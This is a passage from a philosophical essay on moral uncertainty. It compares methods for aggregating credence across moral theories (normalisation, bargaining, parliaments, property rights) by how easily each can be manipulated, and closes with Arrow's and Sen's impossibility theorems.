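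On the family's common scale, the range is now 40. A's score falls to 0.6 × 10/40 = 0.15, B's stays at 0.40, and C scores 0.01. The trustee should restore the chapel because there is a small chance that hens matter, even though restoring it does nothing for hens and both H and H+ rank it below the clinic. This is the same kind of failure that counted against averaging, because she has gained confidence in H+ and switched to an option that H+ ranks lower. Averaging first would have left A ahead of B by 0.60 to 0.40.

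B also wins under variance normalisation, by 0.85 to 0.42, if H and H+ count equally in the common spread. If the members of a family were instead weighted by credence, which MacAskill and colleagues don't discuss, A would win by 1.10 to 0.85. But even with this weighting, B would win by 0.85 to 0.70 if H+ valued better housing for hens at 100 instead of 40. Adding the option of revealing a friend's secret has a similar effect, but here the trustee's options stay the same and the extreme value comes from a new theory.

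### Amplified copies

Near-copies can also agree about everything except how much is at stake. One theory is an amplified version of another if every difference in choiceworthiness is larger by the same factor. The two theories rank all options and gambles the same way.

MacAskill and colleagues argue that near-copies of a theory can be distinct theories. In their example, Sophie used to think that her friends' welfare mattered more than strangers' welfare, because her relationships gave it extra value. She now thinks that everyone's welfare matters equally, and she could have reached that conclusion in two ways. On Benthamite utilitarianism, relationships add no value, so her friends matter less than she thought. On kinship utilitarianism, she stands in a morally important relationship to everyone, so strangers matter more than she thought.

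The two views always recommend the same actions, but they explain differently why an act is wrong. On kinship utilitarianism, killing a stranger both reduces welfare and violates an obligation arising from a relationship, while on the Benthamite view it only reduces welfare. Different feelings would also be appropriate under each view. Sophie might reasonably be disappointed to learn that her friends matter less than she thought, or feel a new connection to people she has never met.

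Normalisation erases the difference between these views, because dividing by the spread cancels any multiplier. The sum stays the same however Sophie divides her credence between them. The fine-grained principle would also count them as one theory, since they always prescribe the same things. Cancelling the multiplier makes normalisation robust against amplified copies, but MacAskill and colleagues treat it as a reason to deny that normalisation reflects how theories really compare.

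For theories that really can be compared, they propose a universal scale, on which choiceworthiness is a quantity that exists independently of any particular moral theory. They compare it with mass. Many people think everything in the universe could have had twice its actual mass, even though every ratio of masses would be the same. If so, mass is more than a set of relations between objects. If choiceworthiness is similar, two theories can agree about every ratio even though more is at stake according to one than according to the other.

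The verdict then depends on how the agent divides her credence among the amplified versions. Suppose Sophie has credence 0.2 in utilitarianism and 0.8 in a non-consequentialist theory, and she could help some strangers by breaking a promise. On the universal scale, breaking it is worse by 8 on the non-consequentialist theory, better by 10 on Benthamite utilitarianism and better by 50 on kinship utilitarianism. If all her utilitarian credence is in the Benthamite view, she should keep the promise, since 0.8 × 8 = 6.4 is greater than 0.2 × 10 = 2. If it is all in the kinship view, she should break it, since 0.2 × 50 = 10 is greater than 6.4. If she splits the 0.2 between the two views, she should break the promise once her credence in the kinship view passes 0.11.

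Tarsney objects that even if such a scale exists, rival theories may not use it. He imagines an Aristotelian who measures mass in obols and an Einsteinian who measures it in grams. If we assume they agree about the mass of a small metal coin, one obol is 0.72 grams, but if we assume they agree about a balloon full of air, one obol might be 2 grams. The conversion depends on which object we assume they agree about, even if mass is real. MacAskill and colleagues concede that their account assumes a particular view of what value is, and that theories based on a different view may remain incomparable.

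On a universal scale, splitting a theory into near-copies is harmless as long as their credence-weighted average stays the same, because nobody rescales them afterwards. But every positive multiplier defines a distinct theory, so there are infinitely many amplified versions, and a highly amplified one can dominate the sum. If Sophie gives a credence of one in two million to a version of the Benthamite view with values a million times larger, and the rest of her utilitarian credence to the ordinary Benthamite view, the amplified version adds 10,000,000/2,000,000 = 5 to the case for breaking the promise. This brings the total to about 7, which outweighs the 6.4 on the other side.

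MacAskill and colleagues respond that we can judge amplified versions by their plausibility, just as we judge other moral claims. They consider a form of prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for someone in a rich country is worth a million times as much as it is on utilitarianism, and they regard this view as clearly implausible. But even an implausible amplified version will contribute more to the sum than the unamplified one unless our credence in it is at most a millionth of our credence in the unamplified one, and few people can judge plausibility that finely.

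They also deny that it counts against a theory that it can dominate the calculation. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that the explosion would ignite the atmosphere. It would have been absurd to respond that destroying the planet couldn't be so bad because it would dominate the calculation. The comparison supports taking high stakes seriously when there is some reason to believe in them. Teller had described a physical process that other physicists could check, whereas someone who writes a larger multiplier in front of utilitarianism has given no comparable reason.

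### When a new variant deserves credence

When someone describes a new variant of a theory, the agent should first ask whether her existing credence already covers it. If she believed that some form of prioritarianism was true without having a particular form in mind, her credence in prioritarianism already includes the new variant. The variant's credence should come out of that credence, and her total credence in prioritarianism should stay the same.

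Describing a variant can legitimately raise the total if the variant escapes an objection that had led the agent to reject the parent theory. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of Frances Kamm and Thomas Nagel, who find utilitarianism implausible because it posits no rights and so leaves people without a dignity that only rights can confer. Another theory has the same structure but includes rights not to be killed and equally strong rights to be saved. The objection doesn't apply to this version, so a reader who had lowered their credence in utilitarianism only because of that objection now has a reason to restore some of it.

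The size of the increase should depend on how much the objection had lowered the reader's credence. If the reader's credence in utilitarianism was 0.2 and would have been 0.3 without the objection, the new version might raise the total to about 0.3. If someone describes nine more versions that include the right to be saved in slightly different ways, all ten should share that extra 0.1, since they answer the same objection.

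A variant may also be a theory the agent had never considered. A cautious agent might have credence 0.42 in F, 0.48 in G, and 0.10 in theories that nobody has formulated yet. She can't score an option on a theory that nobody has described, so that 0.10 has no effect on the sum. If she hears of a new relative of F and gives it 0.08 of the reserved credence, the F family has 0.50 and overtakes G on any question where the family and G disagree by equal normalised amounts. The laws of probability allow this, but she needs some reason to give the new theory the reserved credence beyond its being the first to be described.

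Good arguments can mislead an agent who hears them from only one side. An adviser who favours F might spend a year finding versions of it that avoid the usual objections, while nobody does the same for G. Each new version may deserve some credence on its merits, but the agent should also consider how likely it is that a similar effort would have repaired G. If she thinks G would have benefited as much, she has little reason to let the adviser's work change how she divides her credence between the two families.

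## Which methods of aggregation resist which manipulation?

An adviser can try to change an agent's verdict by adding an option she won't choose, persuading her to count an impossible one, listing an option twice, or splitting a theory into versions that divide its credence between them. A method that resists one of these manipulations is often vulnerable to another.

Earlier cases show how range and variance normalisation, the Borda rule and My Favourite Theory respond to most of the manipulations. The Borda rule counts impossible options as much as possible ones, so B′, the slightly worse version of B, earns B the same extra points whether or not the agent could choose B′. Splitting the trustee's theory F into Fa and Fb also changes the Borda result. F's averaged values put the clinic first and tie the other three options, so the clinic beats the chapel by 1.4 to 0.6. If the trustee scores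 Fa and Fb separately, the chapel wins by 0.6 to 0.2.

My Favourite Theory uses only the ranking of the theory with the most credence, so adding or duplicating an option can't change the order of the others. Adding an impossible option doesn't change the agent's choice, because the agent takes the highest-ranked option that is possible. But splitting the favourite theory into several versions divides its credence, which can leave a different theory with the most.

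### Fixed exchange rates

The most direct defence is to stop computing the scale from the options. An agent with a fixed exchange rate decides once how many units of choiceworthiness on one theory equal one unit on another, and uses that rate in every decision. At a rate of one to one, keeping the promise to her friend scores 0.6 × 10 = 6 and breaking it scores 4. Revealing the secret scores −54 + 2 = −52, and the other two scores do not change. Each option's score depends only on its own values, so duplicates and impossible options do not affect the other scores. A split that preserves the credence-weighted average is also harmless, as it is on a universal scale.

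The difficulty is finding the rate. As the example of total and average utilitarianism showed, much can depend on the case an agent uses to calibrate two theories. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd doubts that theories are comparable even in a case that looks easy, where one form of utilitarianism counts only human welfare and another counts the welfare of all animals. MacAskill and colleagues think it obvious that saving a human life matters equally on both. Lloyd replies that the two views disagree about how to treat humans, since only the second ever permits harming a human to benefit animals. We could just as well say that a human life matters more on the first view, because it counts only human welfare.

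Lloyd's alternative is possible but seems less natural, because both views base the reason to save someone on her welfare, and adding a reason to help hens doesn't weaken that reason. Other pairs of theories are harder to compare. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) compare an absolutist theory that contains only permissions and prohibitions with a form of utilitarianism that only ranks outcomes as better or worse. It is unclear what quantity these two theories could share.

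An arbitrary rate also gives an adviser something to manipulate. In the promise case, breaking the promise wins if a unit on T₂ is worth more than 1.5 units on T₁. Calibrating utilitarianism and prioritarianism on people of 64 instead of people of 16 changed the rate by a factor of 1.8, so the choice of example can easily be enough to change the verdict. The chosen rate then applies to every later decision, and it does not limit fanaticism.

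### A local unit

An agent could instead set the rate with something small and familiar, for example by assuming that £100 is equally valuable on every theory and dividing each theory's values by its value for £100. If that value is 2 on both T₁ and T₂, keeping the promise scores 0.6 × 10/2 = 3 and breaking it scores 2. Betrayals, changes to the past and the fate of ten billion people don't affect these scores.

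The method goes wrong when money has almost no value on a theory. Suppose £100 is worth only 0.01 on T₁, because money adds almost nothing to loyalty. Keeping the promise is now worth 1,000 units on T₁, while breaking it is still worth 5 on T₂. The agent should keep the promise if her credence in T₁ is above about 0.5%. T₁ is now fanatical in effect, although it doesn't imply that the stakes are enormous. If money is worth nothing on T₁, the agent has to divide by zero. If extra money is harmful, as on an ascetic theory, the unit is negative, and dividing by it reverses the theory's ranking.

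A small bundle of resources would reduce this risk, since few theories are indifferent to all of money, free time and a friend's help. But the contents of the bundle would affect the verdict, because including more of what T₁ values makes T₁'s unit larger and so gives T₁ less influence.

The value of money also depends on what it can buy. If a new charity can use £100 to do something worth 5 on T₁, the score for keeping the promise falls from 3 to 1.2, and breaking it ranks higher. The same happens if the agent counts a charity that doesn't exist. She could refuse to update the unit, but then she would be using a fixed exchange rate. Near-copies of a theory can also cause trouble, because versions that value £100 differently end up on different scales.

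### My Favourite Option

*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) compares My Favourite Option with My Favourite Theory using the example of Kira, who is ordering dinner.

| Dish | Human welfare only (40%) | Vertebrate welfare (30%) | All animal welfare (10%) | Never eat pork (20%) | Chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permitted | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40% |
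| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permitted | Wrong | Permitted | 50% |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permitted | Permitted | 30% |

My Favourite Theory selects the pork pie, and My Favourite Option selects the linguine, the dish most likely to be right.

Adding a terrible option has no effect, since it isn't the best on any theory. But adding an attractive one can split the support for an existing option. Suppose an agent has credence 0.4 in a theory on which she should keep her promise, and 0.3 in each of two theories on which she should help a stranger instead. Helping wins by 0.6 to 0.4. She then realises that she could help either in person or by phone. One of the two theories favouring help slightly prefers going in person, and the other slightly prefers phoning. Each way of helping now has 0.3, so keeping the promise wins with 0.4, although she is still 60% sure that either way of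 helping would be better.

Exact duplicates don't split support in this way, because any theory that ranks one copy best ranks the other best too. Impossible options can take support from possible ones if the agent includes them in the option set. In the original promise case, undoing a past betrayal would be the best option on T₁, so keeping the promise would lose all its support. Versions of a theory also split their support if they rank different options best, as Fa and Fb do about the wetland.

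The rule resists manipulation with terrible options because it ignores how much better one option is than another. Lloyd describes a choice with credences of 0.51 and 0.49 in two theories. One option is excellent on the first theory and terrible on the second, another is the reverse, and a third is nearly the best on both. My Favourite Option and My Favourite Theory both select the first option. Suppose the theories share a common unit, and the first option is worth 10 on the first theory and −10 on the second, while the third is worth 9 on both. The third option then has an expected choiceworthiness of 9, and the first only 0.2.

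### Drawing a theory at random

The agent can also reflect her credences by holding a lottery. She draws a theory, with each theory's chance equal to her credence in it, and does whatever that theory ranks highest. In the promise case, she has a 60% chance of keeping the promise.

Adding an option doesn't change the agent's chances of choosing each existing option unless the new one becomes some theory's favourite, in which case she might choose it. If the winning theory's favourite is impossible, she takes the best available option according to that theory. Duplicating an option doesn't make it more likely to be chosen, and copies of a theory share the original's chance of winning. Splitting a theory into several versions matters only if they have different favourites.

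The lottery never selects a compromise that no theory ranks first. In Lloyd's example, it picks the first option 51% of the time and the second 49%, so its expected value is 0.2 on the first theory and −0.2 on the second. The third option is worth 9 on both theories, but the lottery never picks it because it is neither theory's first choice.

The lottery can also select an action that the agent is almost certain is wrong. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine someone who could stop a runaway trolley and save two strangers by pushing George, a man with a heavy backpack, into its path. If she has 10% credence in a theory that requires this, the lottery gives George a 10% chance of dying. They think she should not push him.

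### Nash bargaining

Bargaining theory offers a way to find compromises without setting an exchange rate. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral theories as if they were people negotiating over what the agent should do. They use a weighted form of the mathematician John Nash's solution, which selects the option or lottery with the highest product

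NP(A) = Πᵢ (CWᵢ(A) − dᵢ)^C(Tᵢ).

Here dᵢ is the value on theory Tᵢ of the disagreement point, which in ordinary bargaining is the outcome if the talks fail. Each factor in the product is a theory's gain over that point, raised to the power of the agent's credence in the theory. An option that is worse than the disagreement point on any theory isn't eligible.

Multiplying one theory's values by ten multiplies every product by the same amount, so the choice of unit doesn't affect the ranking of options. Splitting a theory into exact copies doesn't affect it either, because x^p × x^q = x^(p + q). Splitting it into near-copies can. Suppose an option is 10 above the disagreement point on a theory, and the agent splits the theory into two equally likely versions on which the gains are 16 and 4. The average gain is still 10, but together the versions affect the product as much as one theory with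 a gain of √(16 × 4) = 8, so disagreement between them counts against the option.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe Abdullah, who has four applications for a charitable grant. He divides his credence between a utilitarian view that counts all sentient animals and one that counts only humans.

| Application | All species | Humans only |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
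| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Eradicating a disease locally | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

Suppose Abdullah's credences are equal and the disagreement point is to make no grant, worth 0 on both views. We can then compare the products of the two gains, since taking the square root doesn't change their order. Eradicating the disease scores 15 × 9 = 135, cash transfers score 100 and the leaflets score 0. Eradicating the disease also beats every lottery over the applications. Adding the research on rats doesn't change these results, and neither would adding a duplicate application or one that he had no power to fund.

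This stability depends on the fixed disagreement point. Moral theories don't really negotiate, so nothing determines what would happen if they failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider one disagreement point that assigns each theory its worst value on the menu. Without the research on rats, that value is 10 on the first view and 0 on the second. Eradication wins with a product of 5 × 9 = 45, and the other two options score 0. Adding the research lowers the first view's disagreement value to −50. Cash transfers now score 60 × 10 = 600 and eradication scores 65 × 9 = 585, so Abdullah switches to cash transfers because he has received a proposal he would never fund. As with range normalisation, the terrible option weakens the theory on which it is terrible, and an impossible proposal would do the same if he counted it.

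Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest taking the worst values only from the Pareto frontier, which leaves out dominated options. That restores the grant for disease eradication in this case. But if the research were worth 10.5 on the view that counts only humans, nothing would dominate it, and cash transfers would win again. They acknowledge that normalising variance over the frontier gives about the same protection, so this remedy gives bargaining no special advantage.

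In the promise case, the agent can choose any lottery between the two options. With a disagreement point of 0 on both theories, Nash bargaining gives keeping the promise a probability of 60%. This probability falls by 4 percentage points for each unit by which a new option lowers T₁'s disagreement value. If revealing the secret is worth −5 on T₁, the probability falls to 40%, and if it is worth −15 or less, she never keeps the promise.

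Using "do nothing" as the disagreement point prevents this manipulation through the menu, but anyone who can change what happens by default can still manipulate the result in the same way. If an acquaintance arranges things so that staying at home would break a second promise, worth −15 on T₁, the agent should break the first promise with certainty.

### Decisions taken together or apart

The result of Nash bargaining can also depend on whether the agent treats two decisions as one. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. In their example, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give a fixed sum either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to support homeless people. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism and a common-sense theory.

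| Combined option | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, support the homeless | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support the homeless | −10 | 10 |

Under Nash bargaining, Jenny should toss a coin for each decision if she takes them separately, because each has two options and the theories rank them in opposite orders. The two tosses make all four combinations equally likely, which gives an expected value of 0 on both theories. If she instead treats the four combinations as options in a single choice, she should let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 on both theories. Someone who can schedule the decisions in separate meetings can therefore change the outcome without adding an option.

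Greaves and Cotton-Barratt write that maximising expected choiceworthiness has no direct equivalent of this problem, provided that every theory treats the two issues as separable. That holds if the scale stays fixed. But under narrow range normalisation, each of Jenny's separate decisions is a tie, while in the combined decision the case for letting two die outweighs the case for killing one by 0.475 to 0.025.

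Another drawback of Nash bargaining is how it treats gambles. Suppose a donor has credence 0.6 in a theory that favours a charity for the poor and 0.4 in one that favours a charity for animals. If value on both theories is proportional to the money given, and the disagreement point is each theory's worst outcome, Nash bargaining recommends splitting the money 60 to 40. It ranks this split equal to a lottery that gives all the money to the charity for the poor with probability 0.6 and all of it to the charity for animals otherwise. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be as happy to toss a weighted coin. They think this counts against the method, because someone who wants moral compromise should distinguish between a safe option and a gamble on an extreme one.

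Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude in their preprint that bargaining is worse than at least one form of maximising expected choiceworthiness. In the version published in 2024, they call it an open question whether bargaining is better than the normalised form.

### Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining

The guarantee that unchosen options don't matter comes from one of Nash's axioms, the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Critics have suggested that a bargainer may reasonably aspire to more when a better outcome becomes possible. In 1975, the economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced Nash's axiom with a monotonicity axiom. Their solution gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could get without leaving anyone below the disagreement point.

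Suppose an agent has equal credence in a theory of loyalty and a theory of doing good. She can visit a friend and run a short errand for a stranger on the way, which is worth 10 on the loyalty theory and 4 on the other, or she can help the stranger all afternoon, which is worth 0 and 10. The disagreement point is staying at home, which is worth 0 on both theories. Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining gives the visit a probability of 62.5%, at which each theory gets 62.5% of its largest possible gain.

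She then learns that she could take her friend away for the weekend, which is worth 14 on loyalty and 0 on doing good, so the largest gain on loyalty is now 14. The probability of the visit rises to about 76%, where each theory gets about 54% of its largest gain. She never takes the trip, but its availability shifts her choice towards loyalty. Under Nash bargaining, the probability of the visit is about 83% whether or not the trip is available.

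With the disagreement point fixed, revealing the friend's secret has no such effect. It is far below the disagreement point on loyalty, and it doesn't raise the largest gain on either theory. The incentives are therefore the reverse of those under range normalisation. An advocate of loyalty would look for options that are very good on that theory, and her opponent would gain nothing by suggesting terrible ones. Impossible options can also change the result if the agent counts them. If undoing a betrayal would be worth 100 on loyalty, and the agent uses that as the theory's largest gain, she should visit her friend with certainty. Adding duplicate options doesn't change the largest gains.

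The standard solution ignores credence, so a theory with 1% credence counts as much as one with 99%. The simplest repair is to make the fractions proportional to the agent's credences. With credences of 0.6 and 0.4, this gives a 60% chance of keeping the promise in the original case. But if the agent divides T₁ into two identical copies with credence 0.3 each, the ratio of each copy's fraction to T₂'s must be 3 to 4, and the chance of keeping the promise falls to about 43%. T₁ loses influence because the rule doesn't combine the claims of its copies. Nash's product avoids this because the copies' exponents add up.

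### The parliamentary approach

A moral parliament has delegates for each theory, in proportion to the agent's credences. Nick Bostrom proposed the idea in 2006, and Newberry and Ord develop it with proportional-chances voting. Delegates can negotiate before each casts one vote, and they expect a lottery in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. This gives even a large majority a reason to bargain with a small minority. However, to avoid acting on an option with very little support, Newberry and Ord suggest that the agent choose the option with the most votes. The agent can stipulate that the delegates don't know this, since they are imaginary.

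In Kira's case, delegates for three of the four views strongly oppose the pork pie. The delegates for all animals also object to the clams, but nobody objects strongly to the lentil curry. Newberry and Ord therefore expect the parliament to choose the curry, a compromise that My Favourite Option does not select.

But under negotiation, an option that nobody ends up choosing can change the outcome. In the promise case, T₁ has 60 delegates and T₂ has 40. If the only options are keeping and breaking the promise, no deal is better for both sides than the expected lottery, so the delegates vote 60 to 40 to keep the promise. Now suppose the agent could also reveal the secret, which is worth −90 on T₁ and 11 on T₂. Without a deal, T₂'s delegates will vote to reveal it. The expected lottery is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 90 = −30 on T₁ and 0.4 × 11 = 4.4 on T₂. Both sides would do better if everyone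 voted to break the promise and help the stranger, which is worth 0 on T₁ and 10 on T₂.

T₂'s delegates have in effect threatened to betray the friend. They might settle for less, since any deal in which at least 44 delegates vote to help the stranger is at least as good for them as the lottery. Newberry and Ord don't specify which deal the delegates would reach. Under Nash bargaining with the expected lottery as the disagreement point, the stranger gets all the votes. An impossible option can also serve as a threat if it appears on the ballot.

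Using a lottery for the negotiations and a plurality vote for the decision creates another weakness. In the earlier example, the agent could help a stranger in person or by phone. The 60 delegates who want her to help have no reason to agree on one method, because under a lottery the chance that she helps is 60% either way. They split 30 to 30, and the promise wins the vote with 40. Two exact duplicates could produce the same result. The agent could prevent this by letting the lottery decide, but she would then sometimes act on an option with very little support.

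Splitting a theory into exact copies doesn't change the result, because ten groups of nine utilitarian delegates have the same votes as one group of 90. Groups with different interests can strike different deals, so near-copies may change the result.

Newberry and Ord also recognise that the parliament can produce cycles, and that voting separately on each decision can lead to a sequence that every theory ranks below another available one. They note that a single vote on all the decisions of a lifetime would avoid the problem, but that nobody could work out its result.

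They argue that a parliament finds compromises better than maximising expected choiceworthiness does. Suppose two extreme options are worth 10 and 0 on one theory and 0 and 10 on the other, and a compromise is worth 4 on both. The compromise never has the highest expected choiceworthiness, whatever the exchange rate or the agent's credences. But with equal credences, delegates who judge gambles by their expected value would also reject it under proportional-chances voting, because the lottery they expect between the two extremes is worth 5 on each theory.

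### Property rights over resources

Lloyd proposes giving each theory a share of the agent's resources instead of a share of the votes. An imaginary representative of each theory owns a share equal to the agent's credence in that theory and can spend or trade it. If a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations, she divides her money between those causes in the same proportions. Adding a proposal that neither representative would fund doesn't change this division. If a theory is split into exact copies, their shares add up to the original share, but versions that favour different causes would spend their shares differently.

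Kaczmarek and colleagues develop a related view, the Moral Marketplace Theory, in which the representatives trade by Nash bargaining. The disagreement point is what happens if each spends its own share as its theory recommends. In their example, Jane has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, the view that it is bad to create new people. The table shows the value of giving all her money to each cause.

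| Cause | Total utilitarianism | Anti-natalism |
|---|---|---|
| Fertility treatment | 10 | −10 |
| Contraception | −10 | 10 |
| Bed nets against malaria | 3 | 3 |

If the representatives spend separately, half the money goes to fertility treatment and half to contraception, and the effects cancel out. Both would rather spend everything on bed nets, so Jane should do that.

The result depends on an option that receives no money. Without a contraception charity, the anti-natalist representative would spend its half on bed nets, and the other half would still go to fertility treatment. That outcome is worth 6.5 on total utilitarianism and −3.5 on anti-natalism, and no other division is better on both, so Jane should split her money equally between fertility treatment and bed nets. When a contraception charity opens, she should move all her money to bed nets. Nash's independence axiom doesn't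 prevent this, because the new charity changes the disagreement point. Jane would also give everything to bed nets if she mistakenly counted a contraception charity that had closed.

Duplicating a cause has no effect in the Moral Marketplace. Duplicating a theory is also harmless if credences enter the Nash product as exponents. If each representative instead contributed one factor, a theory with two copies would count twice.

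Lloyd tentatively uses a rule called Position Maximin instead of Nash's solution, because Nash's solution requires theories to rank gambles by expected value, and some plausible theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes. Position Maximin considers only deals that no representative ranks below the disagreement point and that can't be improved for one representative without making another worse off. For each representative, it scores a deal by the fraction of these deals that are no better for that representative. It then picks the deal whose lowest score is highest.

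This rule counts deals, so duplicates can change the result. Suppose one representative ranks three deals X, Y, Z and another ranks them Z, Y, X. Y wins because both give it a score of 2/3, while X and Z each have a lowest score of 1/3. Adding two exact duplicates of X makes five deals. Y's lowest score then falls to 2/5, X's rises to 3/5, and X wins. Lloyd assumes that resources such as time have a natural measure, which would settle how to count deals about hours of work, but a list of separate options has no such measure.

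For indivisible choices, Lloyd gives each theory lottery tickets, which the representatives can trade before the draw. This allows compromises that a simple lottery would not, but it also allows the same threats as in the parliament.

Contracts about future choices can reduce the problem of small worlds. In one of Lloyd's examples, an agent has 100 units of a resource to spend now and another 100 later. The first decision matters more on one theory, and the second matters more on the other. If each theory's representative controls half of the resources both times, the result is worth 750 on each theory, but this rises to 1,100 if each gives up its share in one decision for full control of the other. However, the agent has to predict the choices she will face to work out these contracts.

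The property-rights approach is insensitive to how much is at stake on one theory compared with another. If an agent moves her credence from a theory to a version of it amplified a hundredfold, the approach's recommendations stay the same. Lloyd accepts this because he thinks such comparisons between theories are impossible. Someone who thinks they are sometimes possible would have to regard this insensitivity as a serious defect.

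### The methods compared

The methods that ignore unchosen options either use only what each theory ranks first or rely on something the agent fixed in advance, such as an exchange rate or a disagreement point. In the table, "yes" means the change can affect which of the original options wins, or how likely each is to win. "Near-copies" means exact copies of a theory are harmless, but versions with different values may not be.

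| Method | Unchosen option added | Infeasible option counted | Option duplicated | Theory split, credence conserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow range | Yes | Yes | No | Near-copies |
| Narrow variance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-copies |
| Broad variance | No | Through the reference set | Through the reference set | Near-copies |
| Borda | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-copies |
| My Favourite Theory | No | No | No | Yes |
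| Fixed exchange rates | No | No | No | No, if the average stays the same |
| Local unit | Only as a new use for the money | Only as a new use for the money | No | Near-copies |
| My Favourite Option | If it is a theory's new favourite | If it is a theory's new favourite | No | If the versions' favourites differ |
| Credence-weighted lottery | No | No | No | If the versions' favourites differ |
| Nash, fixed disagreement point | No | No | No | Near-copies |
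| Nash, worst values on the menu | Yes | Yes | No | Near-copies |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, fixed disagreement point | If attractive | If attractive | No | Yes, if weighted by credence |
| Parliament with a final plurality vote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-copies |
| Moral Marketplace | Yes | Yes | No | Near-copies, with credences as exponents |
| Property rights with Position Maximin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Near-copies |

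## Could any method resist all of them, and should it?

Of the methods compared, fixed exchange rates came closest to resisting every change, but the rates they need between theories may not exist. Social choice theorists have proved that a method without such rates has to give up something else. Their best-known results use a condition called the independence of irrelevant alternatives, a name used for more than one requirement.

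### Two kinds of independence

Suppose a planning official must decide what to do with a derelict site. She has credence 0.55 in T₁, on which only human welfare matters, and 0.45 in T₂, on which only ecosystems matter.

| Option | T₁ (credence 0.55) | T₂ (credence 0.45) |
|---|---|---|
| Flats | 10 | 0 |
| Nature reserve | 6 | 10 |
| Landfill | 0 | 0 |

Under narrow range normalisation, the reserve beats the flats by 0.78 to 0.55. If the landfill company withdraws its bid, the flats win by 0.55 to 0.45. The flats also win if the bid remains but the landfill is worth 5.5 on T₁ instead of 0. T₁'s range is then only 4.5, and the flats beat the reserve by 1.22 to 1.18.

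Withdrawing the landfill shows that the method violates Contraction Consistency. This condition says that if options are removed while every theory's values stay the same, any of the best options that remain must still be the best, and no other option may join them. Revaluing the landfill shows that the method violates the pairwise condition. This condition says that if the list of options and every theory's values for two of them stay the same, the method must rank those two the same way, even if the values of other options change.

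People often confuse these conditions. Arrow illustrated his own condition with a candidate who dies after the votes are in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out that the example seems not to illustrate it, because a death shortens the list of candidates without changing anyone's preferences.

Narrow normalisation uses only the options on the menu, but no single ranking fits all its choices. Broad normalisation produces a single ranking, but the value of an option outside the menu can alter it. If the official normalises over all three uses of the site, the reserve wins whether or not the landfill is available. But it would lose if the landfill were worth 5.5 on T₁, even if nobody had offered to build one. Arrow's original condition required choices that maximise a single ranking to depend only on preferences over the available options. For a menu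 of two, that amounts to the pairwise condition.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining a finite number of people's rankings can meet all five of his conditions when there are at least three options. With moral theories in place of people, the conditions are as follows.

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for every combination of rankings the theories might give. |
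| Ordering | It ranks all the options, perhaps with ties, and never in a cycle. |
| Weak Pareto | If every theory ranks A above B, so does the method. |
| Non-dictatorship | No theory's strict rankings always prevail, regardless of the others. |
| Pairwise independence | The ranking of A and B depends only on how each theory ranks A and B. |

None of these conditions requires theories to count equally, so the theorem still holds when theories have unequal credences. But unequal credences make a dictator easier to accept. If the official were 99% sure of T₁, she might be content to let it settle nearly everything. The dictator can also change when her credences change, because the theorem applies to each division of credence separately. My Favourite Theory makes the theory with the most credence a dictator, but it meets the other four conditions, provided that less credible theories break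 ties.

Comparing the options two at a time and weighting each theory by its credence doesn't avoid the problem. A theory with more than half the credence determines the result of every comparison, so it is a dictator. If no theory has that much, the results can form a cycle.

The official could settle for less than a full ranking by requiring "better than" to be transitive but not ties, so that A can tie with B and B with C even though A beats C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that only oligarchies then meet Arrow's other requirements. In an oligarchy, a group of voters prevails whenever its members agree, and each member can veto a verdict that goes against their preference. If all the official's theories belonged to the group, even a theory with 1% credence would have a veto, and the flats would tie with the reserve.

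Susan Hurley objected to applying unrestricted domain to moral values. A person can change their mind about two options, but a moral criterion can rank a given pair in only one way. It therefore seems unnecessary for an aggregation method to handle rankings that the criterion could never give.

One reply is that an official who adopts a method for her whole career doesn't know what patterns of disagreement she will meet. This goes beyond Arrow's framework, which fixes the options in advance, but related theorems need only one set of rankings. They replace pairwise independence with the requirement that the method treat A and B the same way as C and D if the theories disagree about both pairs in the same pattern. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, notes that these theorems need many options and sufficiently varied rankings.

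The economist Paul Samuelson ridiculed this requirement because it excludes facts other than preferences. For example, it treats taking from the rich to give to the poor the same as the reverse. That objection is weaker for moral theories, since a complete theory's ranking already reflects every fact it counts as relevant.

### Why the extra numbers don't help

Arrow's theorem uses only rankings, whereas T₁ and T₂ also specify how large one gap is relative to another. Sen proved in 1970 that this extra information doesn't remove the impossibility if the theories have no common unit.

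Suppose T₁ values the flats at 10 and the reserve at 6. On an interval scale, we can multiply all its values by 0.025 and add 9.75 without changing the theory. The flats are still worth 10, but the reserve is now worth 9.9. Pairwise independence lets the method use only these two numbers, so it must treat a gap of 4 in the same way as a gap of 0.1. Normally, we would compare the gap with another, such as the gap between the reserve and the landfill, but as Roberts explains, that requires a third option, which pairwise independence excludes. The method can therefore use only the order of the two options, so Arrow's theorem applies.

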